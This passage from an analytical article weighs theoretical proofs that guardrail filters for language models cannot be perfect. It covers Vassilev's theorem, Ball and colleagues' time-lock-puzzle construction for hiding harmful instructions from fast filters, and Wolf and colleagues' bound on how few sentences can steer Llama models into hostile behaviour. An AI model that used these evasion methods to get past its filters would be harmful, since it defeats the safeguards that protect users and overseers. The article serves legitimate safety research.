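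Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The checker can't establish how short a program could print a prompt, but a filter doesn't need to know that. Suppose the library's policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "borrowers". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies. For most of them, nobody can prove how short a program could print them, but a simple search for the word still catches every one.

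A realistic policy forbids prompts because of what they mean or what the answers would make possible. A program may well be unable to decide that in every case, but showing this requires a separate argument. Glukhov and colleagues give one for prompts that contain computer programs, using Rice's theorem, by which no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. They add that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory.

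Vassilev extends his theorem to real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. But when the set of prompts is finite, a perfect filter exists mathematically, as a table that lists every prompt with the right verdict. Vassilev points out that nobody could build this table because there are far too many prompts to test, but that is a limit on resources rather than on what can be proved.

The paper discusses ambiguity at length and calls it the "Achilles' heel" of modern guardrails. Its list of evasive techniques includes "compositional ambiguity", or ambiguity in sentence structure. The main example is a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use. The request could come from a historian, a student or a criminal, so its purpose is uncertain, but its grammar is clear. The same heading also covers pictures made of text characters, which are an unusual format.

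None of these techniques appears in the proof, which treats prompts as strings of bits. It relies on prompts that no short program can print, which include most long texts, however clearly written. Vassilev notes that the proof gives no method for constructing attacks, and he advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their policies.

### A limit that depends on computing time

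An earlier result addresses the problem of a weak filter and a strong model much more directly. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle. Anyone can create one quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps that can't be done in parallel.

The proofs show that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that a fast filter can't tell from the innocent ones. Each harmful prompt hides its instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The two programs therefore interpret the same prompt differently, because of cryptography rather than ambiguous grammar.

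| | Vassilev | Ball and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter can't do | Prove a fact about program length | Tell harmful prompts from innocent ones |
| Why it can't | No consistent proof exists | It has less computing time than the model |
| Which models it covers | All | At least one, built for the proof |
| Main assumption | Unlimited prompts, or very long ones | Time-lock puzzles are secure |

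The second theorem addresses the relevant problem, but it is narrower. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way. No one has shown that a commercial chat model would find and solve such a puzzle inside a normal-looking prompt. The theorem also applies only to filters that are much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. Anthropic's latest design partly avoids the second condition because its probe reads the guarded model's activations. If the model has worked out a hidden meaning, the probe may detect it, although probes can also learn superficial features such as phrasing.

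Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. The result applies only when the harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. They agree that an output filter is easy to build when anyone can tell that an answer is harmful by reading it, as with a list of private loan records.

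### From existence to discovery

Even a correct proof that every filter lets some harmful prompts through would not show whether attackers will find them. Similarly, every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but its security depends on how many combinations there are and how long it takes to try each one.

If a share *f* of the prompts that an attacker might try would get through, finding one takes about 1/*f* attempts on average. If a theorem shows only that *f* is greater than zero, that average could be ten attempts or a number too large for anyone to make in a lifetime. Vassilev's theorem gives no value for *f* and doesn't establish whether the answers would be useful. Anthropic's tests provide evidence on both questions, and the one serious flaw in the final design took 30 hours to find, but this evidence covers only the people who took part and the techniques they knew.

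A theorem can say something about cost if it assumes more about the model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The badly behaved part has a small weight *α*. Under their assumptions, some prompt will bring the model's behaviour to within *ε* of the bad part's, and its length in sentences is

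(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

where *β* measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart from each sentence. The researchers estimated that log 1/*α* was between 18 and 30 for the Llama models they studied and *β* between 5 and 20. With *ε* = 0.01, the prompt would need between about one and seven sentences. Training that made the bad behaviour a million times rarer would add only 14/*β* sentences, or between one and three.

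In their experiments, Llama 2 13B began to behave badly after a few sentences of this kind. But they measured disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can express without any difficult knowledge. They also took the prompts from a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly, and they used no filter. The prompts worked because every sentence pushed the model towards the same bad behaviour, not because they were ambiguous.
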